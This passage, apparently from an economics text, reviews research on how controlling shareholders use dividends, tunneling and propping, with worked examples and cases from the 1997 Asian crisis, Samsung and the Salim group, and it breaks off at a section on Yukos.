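A controller needs to reassure investors about expropriation only if they have noticed the danger. Faccio, Lang and Young (2001), in *Dividends and Expropriation*, looked for signs of this in Western Europe and East Asia, where business groups control many listed companies. They compared each company's dividends with the ratio of the controller's cash-flow stake to his share of the votes. A lower ratio means a stronger temptation to expropriate. For the Brandts the ratio is 30 to 56, or a little over a half.

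A lower value of this ratio went with higher dividends in companies closely tied to a group, where the group controlled more than 20% of the votes, but with lower dividends in loosely tied companies, where it controlled between 10% and 20%. Faccio and colleagues think investors recognised the danger in closely tied companies and insisted on higher dividends, but overlooked it in loosely tied ones. About 15% of the East Asian companies were loosely tied, compared with 3% of the Western European ones.

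This probably reconciles the two models best, since it finds that controllers pay higher dividends in some companies, to reassure investors, and lower dividends in others. But investors' inattention isn't the only possible explanation, because a group with 15% of the votes may have less influence over the dividend.

Companies in business groups paid higher dividends in Europe than in Asia. Having a second large shareholder was associated with higher dividends in Europe but lower dividends in Asia, which suggests that these shareholders restrained the controller in Europe and helped the controller expropriate minority investors in Asia. The Asian pattern did not hold in India, where Suman and Singh found that large companies paid higher dividends between 2009 and 2019 when other large shareholders had bigger stakes, especially if the companies were growing and issuing shares.

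### Dividends that build trust

Comparing companies within one country avoids some of the problems of comparing legal systems. Berzins, Bøhren and Stacescu (2017), in *Shareholder Conflicts and Dividends*, studied private Norwegian companies with a majority shareholder and found that average payout was 50% higher when that shareholder owned 55% of the shares than when they owned 95%. Controllers who simply did what paid best that year would do the opposite, because an owner with 55% has more to gain from diverting money than one with 95%.

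Minority shareholders in companies that paid higher dividends later invested more. When they put in new money, they invested about twice the average dividend they had received in the preceding years. Berzins and colleagues conclude that controllers pay out cash to build trust, then ask for it back when a good project appears.

The Norwegian result has another possible explanation. Minority shareholders who own 45% of a company can put much more pressure on its controlling owner than those who own 5%, so some of the higher dividends may reflect that pressure rather than a wish to earn trust. Norwegian law also protects minority investors strongly, so the study shows reputation adding to legal protection, which is easier than replacing it.

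*Reputation as a governance mechanism?* applies Gomes's argument to Taiwanese companies, most of which have a single controlling shareholder, often with extra votes through a pyramid. Companies paid more in dividends when their controllers had more to gain from expropriation. The pattern was strongest in young, small and growing companies, which usually have the most to gain from investors' trust even though they have the least cash to spare.

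Controllers can also build trust through the timing of dividends. In *Show Me the Money! Dividend Policy in Countries with Weak Institutions*, Ellahie and Kaplan (2021) propose that companies in such countries promise a percentage of each year's profit. Suppose Norvale's target is 40%, and its profit rises from 100 to 150, which raises its target dividend from 40 to 60. If Norvale closes a fifth of the gap each year, it pays 44 this year. If it closes four fifths, it pays 56. Under the second policy, investors can more easily check that they are getting their share, and they know in advance how far the dividend should fall in a bad year.

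In *Do Firms in Developing Countries Use Dividend Policy to Build Trust with Investors?* (2021), a summary for Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, Ellahie and Kaplan report on about 33,000 companies in 85 countries. They found that companies in countries with weak institutions adjust their dividends to profits faster, start paying them at a younger age and more often announce what percentage of profits they will pay out. The quality of a country's institutions explained nearly half of the differences in how fast companies adjusted. These findings are compatible with the low payouts that La Porta and colleagues found, because a company can keep a promise to pay a small percentage. But companies in these countries may also find it hard to borrow in a bad year, which would make their dividends follow profits even if they didn't care about their reputation.

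"Reputation" can mean more than how a controller treats investors. Rahman (2024) found, in data from 22 countries, that companies more concerned about their reputation paid higher dividends, especially where institutional investors monitored them less. Rahman and Zhao found that American companies with bad press for irresponsible conduct also paid higher dividends, apparently to show that the damage to their business would be limited. Such dividends reassure investors about future profits but are little evidence that the owner is honest.

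However, many studies find that controlled companies pay lower dividends than other companies. Sáez Lacave and Gutiérrez Urtiaga cite such results from Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, and conclude that controllers use dividend policy to expropriate minority investors. The low payouts are more striking because controllers have a legitimate reason to want dividends. A small shareholder who needs cash can sell a few shares, but a controller who does so may lose control.

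Sáez Lacave and Gutiérrez Urtiaga also explain why good governance sometimes goes with high dividends and sometimes with low ones. It depends on who sets the dividend. Outsiders will demand more cash when other safeguards fail, while insiders will pay only when something else gives them a reason to. In a controlled company, insiders decide, and they may pay because they want to raise new capital.

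### Paying dividends while tunneling

The rule of equal payment applies only to the money that a company declares as a dividend. Suppose Norvale earns 200, overpays Brandt Haulage by 100 and reports a profit of 100. It pays out half of that profit, which looks generous, and the minority investors receive 35 of the 50. Without the overpayment, paying out half the profit would have given them 70 and left 100 in the company.

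A controller may even pay a dividend to divert attention from tunneling. Sáez Lacave and Gutiérrez Urtiaga note that shareholders usually receive some profits because the controller wants to avoid bad press. Payout figures can therefore mislead, especially when researchers divide dividends by reported profit, because tunneling lowers reported profit and so raises the ratio. Faccio and colleagues also compared dividends with sales, which do not change when a controller tunnels through an inflated haulage bill. But none of these studies measured everything the controllers took.

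### How binding is a dividend?

Minority investors keep the dividends they have already received, but the controller can stop paying at any time. Knyazeva notes that dividends do little to restrain a manager who can discontinue them. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that debt can replace dividends as a way to get cash out of managers' hands. Lenders can sue for interest that a company has promised, while shareholders usually can't sue for next year's dividend. Where courts are weak, however, the threat of a lawsuit is weak too, and the Chinese controllers that Liu and Tian studied used borrowed money for tunneling.

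The main penalty for cutting a dividend is a lower share price. Klaus Gugler and Burcin Yurtoglu found that German share prices fell further after dividend cuts at companies where insiders had more power, which suggests that investors feared what the insiders would do with the cash. A lower share price does little to a controller who will never sell, like the Korean heir, so the security of future dividends depends on how much the controller wants investors' money.

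Companies can cut dividends quickly, as the Asian crisis showed. Sawicki's *Corporate Governance and Dividend Policy in Southeast Asia Pre- and Post-Crisis* follows 100 large companies in five economies from 1994 to 2003. In Thailand, average payout fell from 36.1% of profits before the crisis to 14.3% after it, and in Indonesia from 29.3% to 13.8%. Some of these companies probably needed the cash to survive. After the crisis, but not before it, companies with more independent boards and better audits paid higher dividends, as the outcome model predicts.

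## Did taking rise when prospects collapsed in 1997?

In July 1997 Thailand ran short of the dollars it was using to support its currency, and the baht fell. Investors then pulled money out of Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and South Korea, where currencies and share prices collapsed and output shrank. According to Wang and Albuquerque's *Investor Protection and Exchange Rates*, the crisis reached several Latin American countries later that year, and Brazil and Russia in 1998. Within a few months, a company in one of these countries could face lower sales, higher interest payments and dollar debts that had grown sharply in local currency, so that few of its planned projects still made sense.

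The Asian crisis hit companies whether or not their controlling owners treated investors well, and no company caused it by treating investors badly. This makes it a better test of whether poor prospects lead to more taking than a comparison of fast-growing and slow-growing companies, whose growth may itself depend on how they treat investors.

### What the model predicts

Friedman and colleagues model the amount a controller takes as S = k(1 − αR), where α is his stake, R is what the company earns on each unit he leaves in it, and k is what he would take if R were zero. His stake therefore restrains him only through the company's earnings on the money he leaves. With a 30% stake and R at 1.5, each unit he leaves brings him 0.45. If R falls to 0.8, it brings him 0.24. If the company starts with 100 and k is 40, he takes 22 in good times and 30.4 in the slump.

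Even if nobody had taken anything, the value of shareholders' investment would have fallen by 47%, because 100 invested at a gross return of 0.8 brings back 80 instead of 150. The table adds the effect of taking. Value here means what the investment left after taking brings back.

| Controller's stake | k | Taken when R = 1.5 | Taken when R = 0.8 | Fall in value | Rise if R returns to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
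| 30% | 10 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 48% | 92% |
| 30% | 40 | 22 | 30.4 | 52% | 110% |
| 30% | 80 | 44 | 60.8 | 63% | 168% |
| 10% | 40 | 34 | 36.8 | 49% | 96% |
| 60% | 40 | 4 | 20.8 | 56% | 127% |

Weaker law (a higher k) makes the fall only slightly deeper. Raising k from 10 to 40 quadruples what the controller takes but adds less than five points to the fall, because buyers had already allowed for the 22 when they priced the shares and only the extra 8.4 is new to them.

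A large stake restrains a controller least in a slump, when investors most need the restraint. A controller with 60% takes almost nothing in the boom, so his shareholders have more to lose when he starts taking. One with 10% already takes most of what he would ever want to take. Shares in the first company therefore fall further, though its shareholders are still better off in the slump, with a company worth 63 against 51.

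The formula does not include votes, but a controller who can outvote everyone presumably finds taking easier, which would mean a higher k. If votes beyond his 30% stake doubled k from 20 to 40, the fall would deepen from 49% to 52%.

### Weak protection and the size of the fall

*Corporate Governance in the Asian Financial Crisis* (Johnson, Boone and colleagues, 1999) was the first paper to apply this model to the crisis. It compared emerging-market countries that were open to foreign capital. Measures of corporate governance, above all how effectively a country protected minority shareholders, explained the falls in currencies and share prices better than the usual economic measures, such as money supply growth, the size of foreign reserves and how many imports those reserves could pay for.

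Expropriation can affect currencies because foreigners who expect controllers to take more will sell their shares and then sell the local money they receive. But Johnson and colleagues offer rising expropriation only as a possible explanation, and a comparison of countries can't establish much more than that. There are only a few dozen emerging markets, and those with weak shareholder protection often have weak banks and unreliable governments, which could also frighten investors.

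Comparing companies in the same country removes part of this problem, since they share a currency, a government and courts. Mitton (2002), in *A Cross-Firm Analysis of the Impact of Corporate Governance*, did this for 398 companies in Indonesia, Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Share prices held up better in companies that disclosed more, had large outside shareholders or stuck to one line of business.

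An earlier version of the study, in Mitton's doctoral thesis, *Essays in financial economics* (2000), reports how large the differences were. Mitton used two signs of good disclosure: having one of the six big international accounting firms as auditor, and having American depositary receipts, which are certificates that let a foreign company's shares trade in the United States. Among companies equally valued before the crisis, those with both were worth over 50% more after it, on average, than those with neither. For example, if shares in a company with neither fell from 100 to 40, shares in an equally valued company with both would have fallen to about 60.

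Honesty probably doesn't explain all of this very large difference. A company whose shares trade in New York is likely to be big and well known abroad, and it may earn dollars, which were especially valuable in 1997.

The result for diversified companies is closer to the mechanism in the model. By the end of the crisis, companies with a single line of business were valued over 20% higher than diversified ones that had been worth the same before it. Most of the diversified companies' loss came from those whose divisions had very different prospects. Mitton suspects they were using money from good divisions to support bad ones. The same shareholders own both divisions, so this is not necessarily expropriation, but a controller who moves money freely inside a company can probably also move it out.

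Large stakes held by managers had no significant effect on share performance. Large stakes held by outsiders helped, perhaps because an outsider with a big block has a reason to watch the controller and some power to object. Claessens and Fan report that Karl Lins found a similar pattern in ordinary times. In his study of 1,433 companies in 18 emerging markets, large shareholders outside management were associated with higher company value, especially where the law protected shareholders poorly.

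### Companies whose controllers had extra votes

*Ownership Structure, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Lemmon and Lins, 2003) tests the prediction about control most directly, using 800 companies in eight East Asian countries. In some of them, managers held a lot of the votes and had separated those votes from their cash-flow stake, for example through a pyramid. During the crisis, shares in these companies returned 10–20 percentage points less than shares in the others.

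In the 2001 working-paper version, Lemmon and Lins add that Tobin's Q fell 12% more in the companies where minority investors were most exposed. The result held after they adjusted for country, industry, differences in risk and the strength of the law. They found no sign that companies with a gap between votes and stake were developing differently from the rest before the crisis. A steady decline at badly run companies would have shown up then.

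With the numbers used so far, the model gives a difference of about three points, which is less than ten to twenty. To get around 14 points, the extra votes would have to raise k from 20 to 80, and the controller would then already have been taking 44 out of every 100 during the boom. Because the inputs are invented, this doesn't refute the model, but it suggests that either investors feared very heavy taking or something besides the return on investment changed in 1997.

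Korea provides the most detail about individual owners and lenders. Baek, Kang and Park (2004), in *Corporate governance and firm value*, compared Korean companies during the crisis and found these patterns:

- Shares fell less where foreign investors unconnected with the company held large blocks, and where the company disclosed more.
- Shares fell further in chaebol companies in which the controlling family's ownership was concentrated.
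- Shares also did worse where the controller's votes exceeded his cash-flow stake.
- Companies with other sources of outside finance lost less, while those that borrowed heavily from their main banks lost more.

The finding about families is hard to reconcile with the view that a large stake deters a controller from expropriating minority investors. The formula predicts this result in a slump, but entrenchment would also produce it, since the families with the largest holdings were also the hardest to remove.

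### Other reasons for the falls

All of these studies measure share prices. A share price falls when investors expect more taking, and it also falls for many other reasons.

Controlling owners may have taken no more in 1997 than in 1995, with investors only later noticing problems that already existed. *The Korean Economic Crisis and Corporate Governance System* (Joh 2004) offers considerable support for this explanation. For almost ten years, Korean companies had often earned a return on their shareholders' money below the interest rate on loans. Of the 30 largest chaebol, 13 made losses in 1995. Three of the 30 had defaulted by April 1997, before the baht fell, and three more had defaulted by early November. In Joh's account, foreign banks and investors who withdrew their money made the crisis worse but did not cause it.

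However, Claessens and colleagues found a discount on companies whose controllers had extra votes in data from 1996, so investors already knew which controllers had them. In 1997 they could still have learned how much those controllers had been taking.

Debt is another explanation, and possibly a more important one. The average Korean company in 1997 had debt equal to 396% of its equity, compared with 154% in the United States and 86% in Taiwan. A company with assets of 100 and debt at the Korean average has about 20 left for its shareholders, so a 10% fall in the value of its assets wipes out half of their investment. At the Taiwanese average, they would lose less than a fifth. If companies with powerful controllers also borrowed more, their shares would have fallen further even if the controllers took nothing.

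Researchers who adjust only for the debt in a Korean company's accounts miss some of the debt it could have had to repay, because companies in a chaebol guaranteed one another's loans. Joh reports that a few large, better-performing companies typically guaranteed 80% of their group's debt. For the 30 largest groups, these guarantees were still 92% of equity in 1997, down from 470% in 1993.

A guarantee makes a sound company riskier. It also helps the controller's weaker firms at the expense of the company's minority investors, who are unlikely to have been paid for it. If the company's share price falls because of the guarantee, the fall reflects both risk and expropriation, so it does not favour one explanation over the other.

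Some companies may have lost the prospect of a government rescue in 1997. Korean governments had rescued big companies in trouble in 1972 and again in the 1980s, so lenders and shareholders could reasonably expect another rescue. But by 1997 the six failed groups owed 24 trillion won, or 5.3% of national product, and Joh thinks a rescue on that scale was extremely difficult. If so, chaebol shares should have fallen simply because the implied guarantee had become worth less.

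Malaysia provides better evidence of this kind of loss. In another essay in his thesis, Mitton found that companies with personal connections to senior officials did significantly worse in the crisis than unconnected ones. He found no sign that debt or inefficiency was to blame, and concluded that investors now valued the favours less. But not every favour lost its value, since companies that the government favoured because of their owners' ethnicity did better than others.

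Here too, controllers choose their own stakes. Claessens and Fan describe a study by Sea Jin Chang of about 400 chaebol companies, which found that performance explained ownership, not the reverse. Chang argued that controlling owners use inside information to buy into the group's more promising companies, then shift profits around the group. If so, the companies in which families held small stakes may have been weaker from the start, and would do badly in a crisis even if taking did not increase.

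Finally, investors may have overreacted. In a panic, they first sell what they trust least, and they may sell it for less than it is worth.

### Did the weakly governed companies recover?

In *Do controlling shareholders' expropriation incentives imply a link between corporate governance and firm value?*, Bae, Baek and colleagues (2012) realized that the recovery could help distinguish between these explanations. If controllers take more when investment returns are low, they should take less when returns recover. Shares in weakly governed companies should then rise more than other shares, as the last column of the table shows.

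The explanation from old problems, by contrast, implies that weakly governed companies should not rebound by a larger percentage than well-governed ones. Imagine two companies, each worth 100 before the crisis. The well-governed one falls to 50. The weakly governed one falls to 40, because investors also deduct a fifth for taking that they had previously overlooked. When business recovers, the first returns to 100 but the second only to 80, because investors still apply that deduction. Both have doubled. If the controller had instead taken more only during the slump, the second company would have risen from 40 to 100, a gain of 150%.

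Bae and colleagues found that companies with weaker governance lost more in the crisis and gained more afterwards, in both Asia and Latin America. They studied 608 companies in Korea, 598 in other Asian markets and 302 in Latin America, where they looked at the Argentine crisis of 2001.

This is good evidence against the idea that investors simply discovered old problems and permanently marked the shares down. A second crisis, in another region a few years later, also makes a coincidence less likely.

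It does much less to rule out debt and overreaction, because both also produce a rebound. When assets recover, the company with Korean debts, whose equity fell by half, will see its equity double, while the one with Taiwanese debts will gain about 23%. Shares that panicking investors sold too cheaply will recover once the panic ends, and if investors had been most afraid of weakly governed companies, those companies' shares will rise most. Adjusting for each share's risk before the crisis helps, but a company's risk can change a great deal when its debts suddenly grow relative to its assets.

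Reform is another possible explanation, at least in Korea. The 1999 rules on outside directors raised share prices most where controlling families had reason to tunnel. If investors discovered old problems in 1997 and saw the government start to fix them two years later, prices at badly governed companies would fall further and then rise further, even if no controller adjusted his taking to the return on investment. The Latin American results are valuable here because Korea's reform can't explain them.

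A rebound is also weak evidence of who took what, because it is equally consistent with controllers taking more in the slump and with controllers taking nothing extra while investors expected them to.

### Evidence from profits

Profits reflect what controllers do more directly than share prices, because profits don't depend on investors' fears. If Norvale overpays Brandt Haulage by more in a bad year, Norvale's profit falls by more than the bad year alone would explain.

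Claessens and Fan report that Joh found roughly this pattern in an earlier study of about 5,800 listed and private Korean companies before the crisis. Companies earned less where the controller's votes exceeded his stake, and the difference was larger in years of slow economic growth. Profits were also lower in companies that had invested more in their own group, but higher in those that had invested more in unrelated companies.

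This is probably the best support for the claim that bad times increase taking. The slow years in the data were ordinary slowdowns, with no panic or mass flight of foreign money, so investor overreaction can't explain the result. The contrast between the two kinds of investment also suggests where the money went, because a company that was simply bad at investing should have done badly with both. But this doesn't prove tunneling, since a company might buy shares in a struggling affiliate out of misplaced loyalty or because its managers honestly expected the affiliate to recover.

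The effect in normal years was modest. In her later study of 4,702 annual results from listed companies between 1993 and 1997, Joh found that profits were lower by about 0.2% of sales when the gap between controllers' votes and stakes was ten percentage points wider, and higher by about 0.5% of sales when the family's stake was ten points larger. Controllers' stakes and votes therefore already mattered before the crisis, so the old-problems explanation is partly right, though it can't account for the rebound.

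### Lower returns or lost access to capital?

In the model that Friedman and colleagues use, the controller takes more in a slump only because the return on investment falls, and reputation plays no part. So even if taking did rise, that would not show that controllers stopped caring about their reputation once nobody would lend to them.

Korean companies certainly also lost access to capital, which is a separate force. Bae and colleagues note that the median company could issue neither bonds nor shares during the crisis. Korean banks were in no state to help either, as their proportion of bad loans rose from 6.7% at the end of 1997 to 10.4% nine months later. Companies with other sources of finance lost less, which is consistent with an effect of lost access to capital, but they were also less likely to run out of money and fail.

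A short freeze in the capital market isn't enough to make a patient controller steal. In the repeated-dealing example, the Brandts could net 60 from a theft but would lose outside funding worth 90. If nobody can raise money for three years whatever they do, that funding is worth 66 today, and the family still holds back. A four-year freeze lowers the value to 59, which makes the theft profitable. But if the family feared for its survival and valued next year's money at 0.8 of today's instead of 0.9, future funding would be worth only 40 even without a freeze, less than the 60 from the theft.

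The effect of a freeze also depends on the law. Levine, Lin and Xie, in *Spare tire? Stock markets, banking crises, and economic recoveries*, find that where shareholders have strong protection, stock markets can replace some of the finance that banks stop providing in a banking crisis. A controller in such a country still has a reason to treat minority investors well when banks are failing, because he can still raise money from shareholders. Where protection is weak, a controller loses both his lenders and his potential shareholders, and the courts do little to restrain him.

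Comparing exporters with companies that sold only at home might separate the two forces. The fall in Asian currencies made exporters' goods cheaper abroad, so some had better prospects in 1998 than in 1996, but they also couldn't sell new shares or bonds locally. If their controllers refrained from taking, that would favour the explanation based on returns. If they took as much as controllers of companies that sold only at home, that would favour the explanation based on lost access to capital. The comparison wouldn't be clean, because companies that earn dollars can often borrow abroad when others can't.

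A closed capital market can also make cash more valuable to the controller, regardless of his reputation. Suppose Brandt Haulage is about to lose its trucks to a creditor who will sell them for far less than they are worth to the firm. The family can't borrow, and each unit of cash that reaches the firm now saves 1.5 units of value. When the money goes to another company, the formula is S = k(β − αR), and here β = 1.5. With k at 40, a stake α of 30% and R at 0.8, the family takes 50.4 from Norvale, instead of the 30.4 it would take if β were 1.

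Norvale's value then falls by 66% from its boom level. If the family had fewer votes and k were 20, the value would fall by 55%. The difference of 11 percentage points is within the range Lemmon and Lins found, and it doesn't require a controller who was already taking nearly half of the money in good years. A family with debts throughout its group, as many Korean families had, would have felt this pressure strongly. The payment would look like tunneling to Norvale's minority investors and like a rescue to Brandt Haulage's lenders.

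## Why did some controllers rescue their firms instead?

During the Asian crisis, some controllers turned to propping, the reverse of tunneling, and put private money into their companies. Friedman and colleagues collected several cases from newspaper reports:

- Lee Kun-hee, head of the family that controls South Korea's Samsung group, gave up part of his fortune in 1999 to pay the debts of Samsung Motors, the group's failing carmaker.
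- The controllers of CP Group, a Thai conglomerate, sold businesses in Thailand and China, apparently to raise cash for their listed Thai companies.
- The Salim group, which belonged to one of Indonesia's richest families, sold assets in the Netherlands to support listed companies in Indonesia and the Philippines.

A rescue could mean selling good businesses. CP sold its stakes in a Shanghai motorcycle maker and a brewery, and it sold 75% of Lotus, its Thai chain of discount stores, to the British supermarket company Tesco. According to The Herald's *Tesco adopts the lotus position in eastern move*, Tesco's deputy chairman said that stores of that quality would not normally have come up for sale.

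In the one-period model of expropriation, controllers at best take nothing from their firms, so the model can't explain why some rescue them. Friedman and colleagues therefore extended it to include future gains that the controller could lose and debt that the company must repay.

### What a surviving company is worth to its controller

In the extended model, the company must pay its lenders a fixed sum D every year and can't renegotiate. If it misses a payment, it closes, and the controller loses his share of its future profits and any further chance to take from it.

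Each year he sees the return R before he decides how much to take, S. The company invests the rest of its earnings, I − S, and pays its lenders out of what comes back. If it survives, he gets

α[R(I − S) − D] + S − S²/2k + W

where W is the value to him today of controlling the company from next year on. If it fails, he gets only S − S²/2k. S can also be negative, which means that he puts money in, and the model makes moving money in as costly as moving it out.

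Suppose Norvale has earnings of 100 and owes its lenders 60. The Brandts have their usual 30% stake, k is 40, and the family values Norvale's future at W = 60. (The full model derives W from the family's choices in later years, but a fixed number is enough here.) If the family lets Norvale fail, it does best by taking 40, which is worth 20 after the cost of taking it.

Norvale has to invest 60/R to survive. At R = 0.8 that is 75, so the family can take at most 25. At R = 0.5 it is 120, so the family has to add 20 of its own money. Including the cost of moving that money, the rescue costs the family 25 and leaves it with 35 of the 60, which is more than the 20 it would get by letting Norvale fail. At R = 0.4, the family would have to add 50 at a total cost of 81, so it lets Norvale fail.

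| Return R | Family takes if Norvale has no debt | Family takes if Norvale owes 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 30.4 | 25 |
| 0.6 | 32.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 34 | −20 (a rescue) |
| 0.4 | 35.2 | 40 (Norvale fails) |

The family will add at most about 29, so its behavior changes abruptly at R = 0.46, from adding 29 just above that return to taking 40 just below it. Friedman and colleagues call taking the 40 "looting", to distinguish it from the routine taking that a company can survive.

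A larger debt raises this threshold. If Norvale owed 80 and its future were still worth 60 to the family, the family would take only 20 at R = 1.0 instead of 28, because taking more would bankrupt the company. But it would loot at any return below 0.62. The larger debt therefore restrains the family in a mild slump but leads it to loot in a severe one.

The Brandts don't need goodwill toward minority investors to behave like this. In a good year, with R at 1.5, they get 17 from their share of Norvale's profit and 16, after costs, from what they take, so nearly half of what they are protecting is their ability to keep taking. The minority investors benefit only because they still own shares in a company that survived. They receive nothing in the year of the rescue, since the 120 that Norvale invests at R = 0.5 brings back 60, all of which goes to the lenders.

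A rescue is therefore poor evidence of a controller's character, and the same controller may loot the company later. If the value of Norvale's future fell from 60 to 30, the family would respond to a return of 0.5 by taking 40 instead of adding 20. The value could fall because the family feared losing the company to the state or expected the slump to last. In the general version of the model, a bad year makes further bad years more likely, so the company's future loses value just when it needs a rescue.

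### Borrowing as a promise to rescue

Friedman and colleagues argue that debt can be useful even where courts won't let a lender seize a company's assets, because a company that defaults will generally find it hard to borrow again. The controller has to keep up the payments to preserve the company, so borrowing commits him to supporting it through a moderate slump. Without debt, he could take money in every bad year and the company would survive.

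*Propping and Tunneling* compares these rescues with the "soft budget constraint", the economist János Kornai's term for the situation of state-owned firms that expect the government to cover their losses. That expectation usually makes managers careless, but in the paper's model, expecting a rescue can raise a company's value, because the controller who will have to pay for it has a reason to take less beforehand.

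Investors might even accept some tunneling in exchange for implicit insurance against bankruptcy, according to *Tunneling and propping* (2008), a theoretical paper on pyramids. In its model, investors who foresee tunneling pay less for the shares, so tunneling alone can't justify a pyramid. But an investor might tolerate losing, for example, 2 a year to the controller if his support removed a one-in-twenty chance each year of losing 60, an average loss of 3 a year. This insurance is worth much less if it covers only moderate slumps. Friedman and colleagues think such financing may help explain why countries with weak institutions can grow quickly and then suffer severe crises.

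The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a missed payment closes the company, but some evidence in the same paper suggests otherwise. Bankruptcy in Thailand typically took up to ten years, and Thailand Petrochemical Industries had still not agreed on new terms with its creditors more than two years after it stopped paying them. A controller who can default and remain in charge has less reason to spend his own money.

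### Debt, governance and share prices

If debt makes up for weak safeguards, badly governed companies should borrow more. Friedman and colleagues compared the debts of companies in emerging markets with their governance scores from the brokerage CLSA, whose ratings Durnev and Kim also used. Companies that scored 10 points higher had debt-to-asset ratios 2.3 percentage points lower on average. The difference is small, given that average ratios in Asia's emerging markets ranged from about 22% in the Philippines to 48% in South Korea.

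Asian companies accounted for most of the result. In a larger Asian sample, companies with a big international auditor had debt ratios about 3 points lower, and companies in pyramids had ratios about 2 points higher. The pattern was much weaker in Latin America and Western Europe. Western European companies listed in the United States had more debt than others.

Badly governed companies might borrow more for reasons unrelated to rescues. A company whose shareholders expect expropriation gets a low price for new shares, so its controller may prefer a loan. He may also want the loan to divert the money, as Liu and Tian found in China.

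Friedman and colleagues used the crisis for a more direct test. They assumed that a pyramid makes it easier to move money into a company as well as out of it, so if investors expected rescues, debt should have hurt share prices less in pyramids. They examined 305 non-financial companies in the five worst-hit countries from July 1997 to August 1998. A debt ratio 10 points higher was associated with share returns about 4.4 percentage points lower for companies outside pyramids, but only 1.9 points lower for those inside them.

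This difference was barely significant at the 5% level. Pyramid companies with little debt did worse than similar companies outside pyramids, which suggests that investors feared tunneling there too. Shares in indebted pyramid companies could also have held up because banks were more patient with large groups, even if no controller put in any money.

Friedman and colleagues treat a company's governance as a matter of the controller's taste, although controllers may choose governance and debt together. They had no independent source of variation to separate the two, and they write of the comparisons between governance and debt that "we are not confident that these regressions are properly identified". They also want direct evidence of how much propping occurs, which is hard to find because nobody complains about a rescue and so there is no scandal to report.

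Some evidence comes from Chinese listed companies' announcements of deals with their controllers. *Tunneling or propping* (2011) found that every type of deal it examined could be used for either tunneling or propping, depending on the company's finances, and that both could happen in the same company at different times. This supports the model, in which circumstances matter more than character. *Tunneling and propping up*, another study of these deals, found more tunneling than propping overall. The companies that received support had usually done worse in the previous year, and the state held larger stakes in them. The larger state stakes are consistent with a political motive, since officials may rescue an employer for reasons other than its future profits.

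### Pressure and guarantees at Samsung

The Samsung case fits the model badly. According to its own statement, Samsung announced Lee's contribution and put the carmaker into receivership on the same day, June 30, 1999 (The Auto Channel, *Samsung Motors Files for Court Receivership, Unveils Plan to Retire Debt*, 1999). The French carmaker Renault agreed to buy it the next year. Lee was therefore paying the creditors of a company his group was giving up, so he can't have done it mainly for that company's future profits.

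Pressure from the Korean government is a more likely reason. In December 1998 the five largest chaebol signed a restructuring agreement that included plans to swap businesses with one another. The Financial Services Commission's *Agreement for the Restructuring of the Top 5 Chaebol* (1998) describes the swaps as voluntary, but WardsAuto's *The Short Troubled Life of Samsung Motors* reports that government pressure led to the planned trade of Samsung's carmaker for Daewoo's electronics business. Talks on that swap stalled, and the creditors then pressed Samsung to pay. According to Cho's *Moment of Truth* (2010), Samsung later argued in court that it had made its agreement with the creditors hastily and under abnormal government pressure. Samsung had a motive to say this, because it was contesting the interest it owed.

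Cho reports that other companies in the group, including Samsung Electronics, had also guaranteed the loans. A guarantee can make a rescue worthwhile even if the controller doesn't care about the failing company's future. At R = 0.45, the Brandts would rather take 40 from Norvale and let it fail than spend 47 to save it. But if Brandt Haulage had guaranteed Norvale's debt, it would owe the lenders 33 if Norvale failed, and a rescue would be cheaper for the family than letting that happen. Such guarantees were common in the chaebol, so many controllers must have faced a similar choice.

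Lee did not bear the whole cost either. In August 1999 he agreed to give the creditors 3.5 million shares in Samsung Life, an unlisted insurer, and the group's companies promised to sell them for 2.45 trillion won by the end of 2000. They missed the deadline, and Samsung Life did not list its shares until 2010. The Irish Times' *Samsung faces multi-billion dollar suit* reports that the creditors sued Lee and 28 Samsung companies. Samsung's notice about the final ruling (2015) states that a penalty of 600 billion won had been paid in 2011. *Represented Seoul Guarantee Insurance and other 13 financial institutions in litigation* (2015), by the creditors' lawyers at Hwawoo, reports that the Samsung companies paid it. Minority investors in those companies therefore paid for part of the rescue, although Samsung had promised in 1999 that shareholders would not.

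### Whose money did the Salims use?

Friedman and colleagues describe the Dutch assets that the Salims sold as private. These were probably a 40% stake in Hagemeyer, a trading company. First Pacific was selling the stake for up to $1.6 billion, according to the South China Morning Post's *First Pacific in US$2b asset sale*, and planned to reduce its debts and invest in its troubled subsidiaries. But the stake was not wholly private, because First Pacific was a listed Hong Kong company in which the Salim group held a majority, according to Cohen's *First Pacific Company Limited*, and outside shareholders owned the rest.

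First Pacific also bought 40% of Indofood, the Salims' listed Indonesian noodle maker, in 1999. Friedman and colleagues count this as another case of support, but some of First Pacific's minority investors objected that they were paying to prop up the Indonesian company. It isn't clear that Indofood got the money. First Pacific's April 1999 announcement, *Discloseable and Connected Transaction*, describes a plan to buy existing shares from the Salims and their partners, which would put no cash into Indofood. When the purchase went through in September, First Pacific paid part of the price by issuing 261 million of its own shares to the sellers' companies, according to HKEX's *Securities (Disclosure of Interests) Daily Summaries*.

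The family had political reasons for such a sale. It owed the Indonesian government more than $500 million for the bailout of its bank, and the South China Morning Post's *Indonesian officials baulk at foreign buy of stake in Indofood* reports that some officials wanted to take over Indofood as repayment. Selling to First Pacific may have helped keep the company out of their hands while leaving it under the family's control. The Jakarta Post (2014) describes how hard Anthony Salim, who ran the group, worked to hold on to Indofood while politicians called for the group's assets to be confiscated. In this respect the case does fit the model, because Indofood, unlike Samsung Motors, had a future worth protecting. It mainly sold staple foods, and sold as much of them during the crisis as before.

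## Why did Yukos turn from stripping assets to openness?

The Russian crisis came a year after Asia's, and few controlling owners in Russia rescued their companies. Friedman and colleagues note that most of the banks and firms that collapsed after the August 1998 devaluation were completely looted, leaving creditors and minority investors with nothing. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos, also stripped its subsidiaries during the crisis, yet within four years Yukos had a reputation as one of the best-governed companies in Russia.

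### How the owners stripped the subsidiaries

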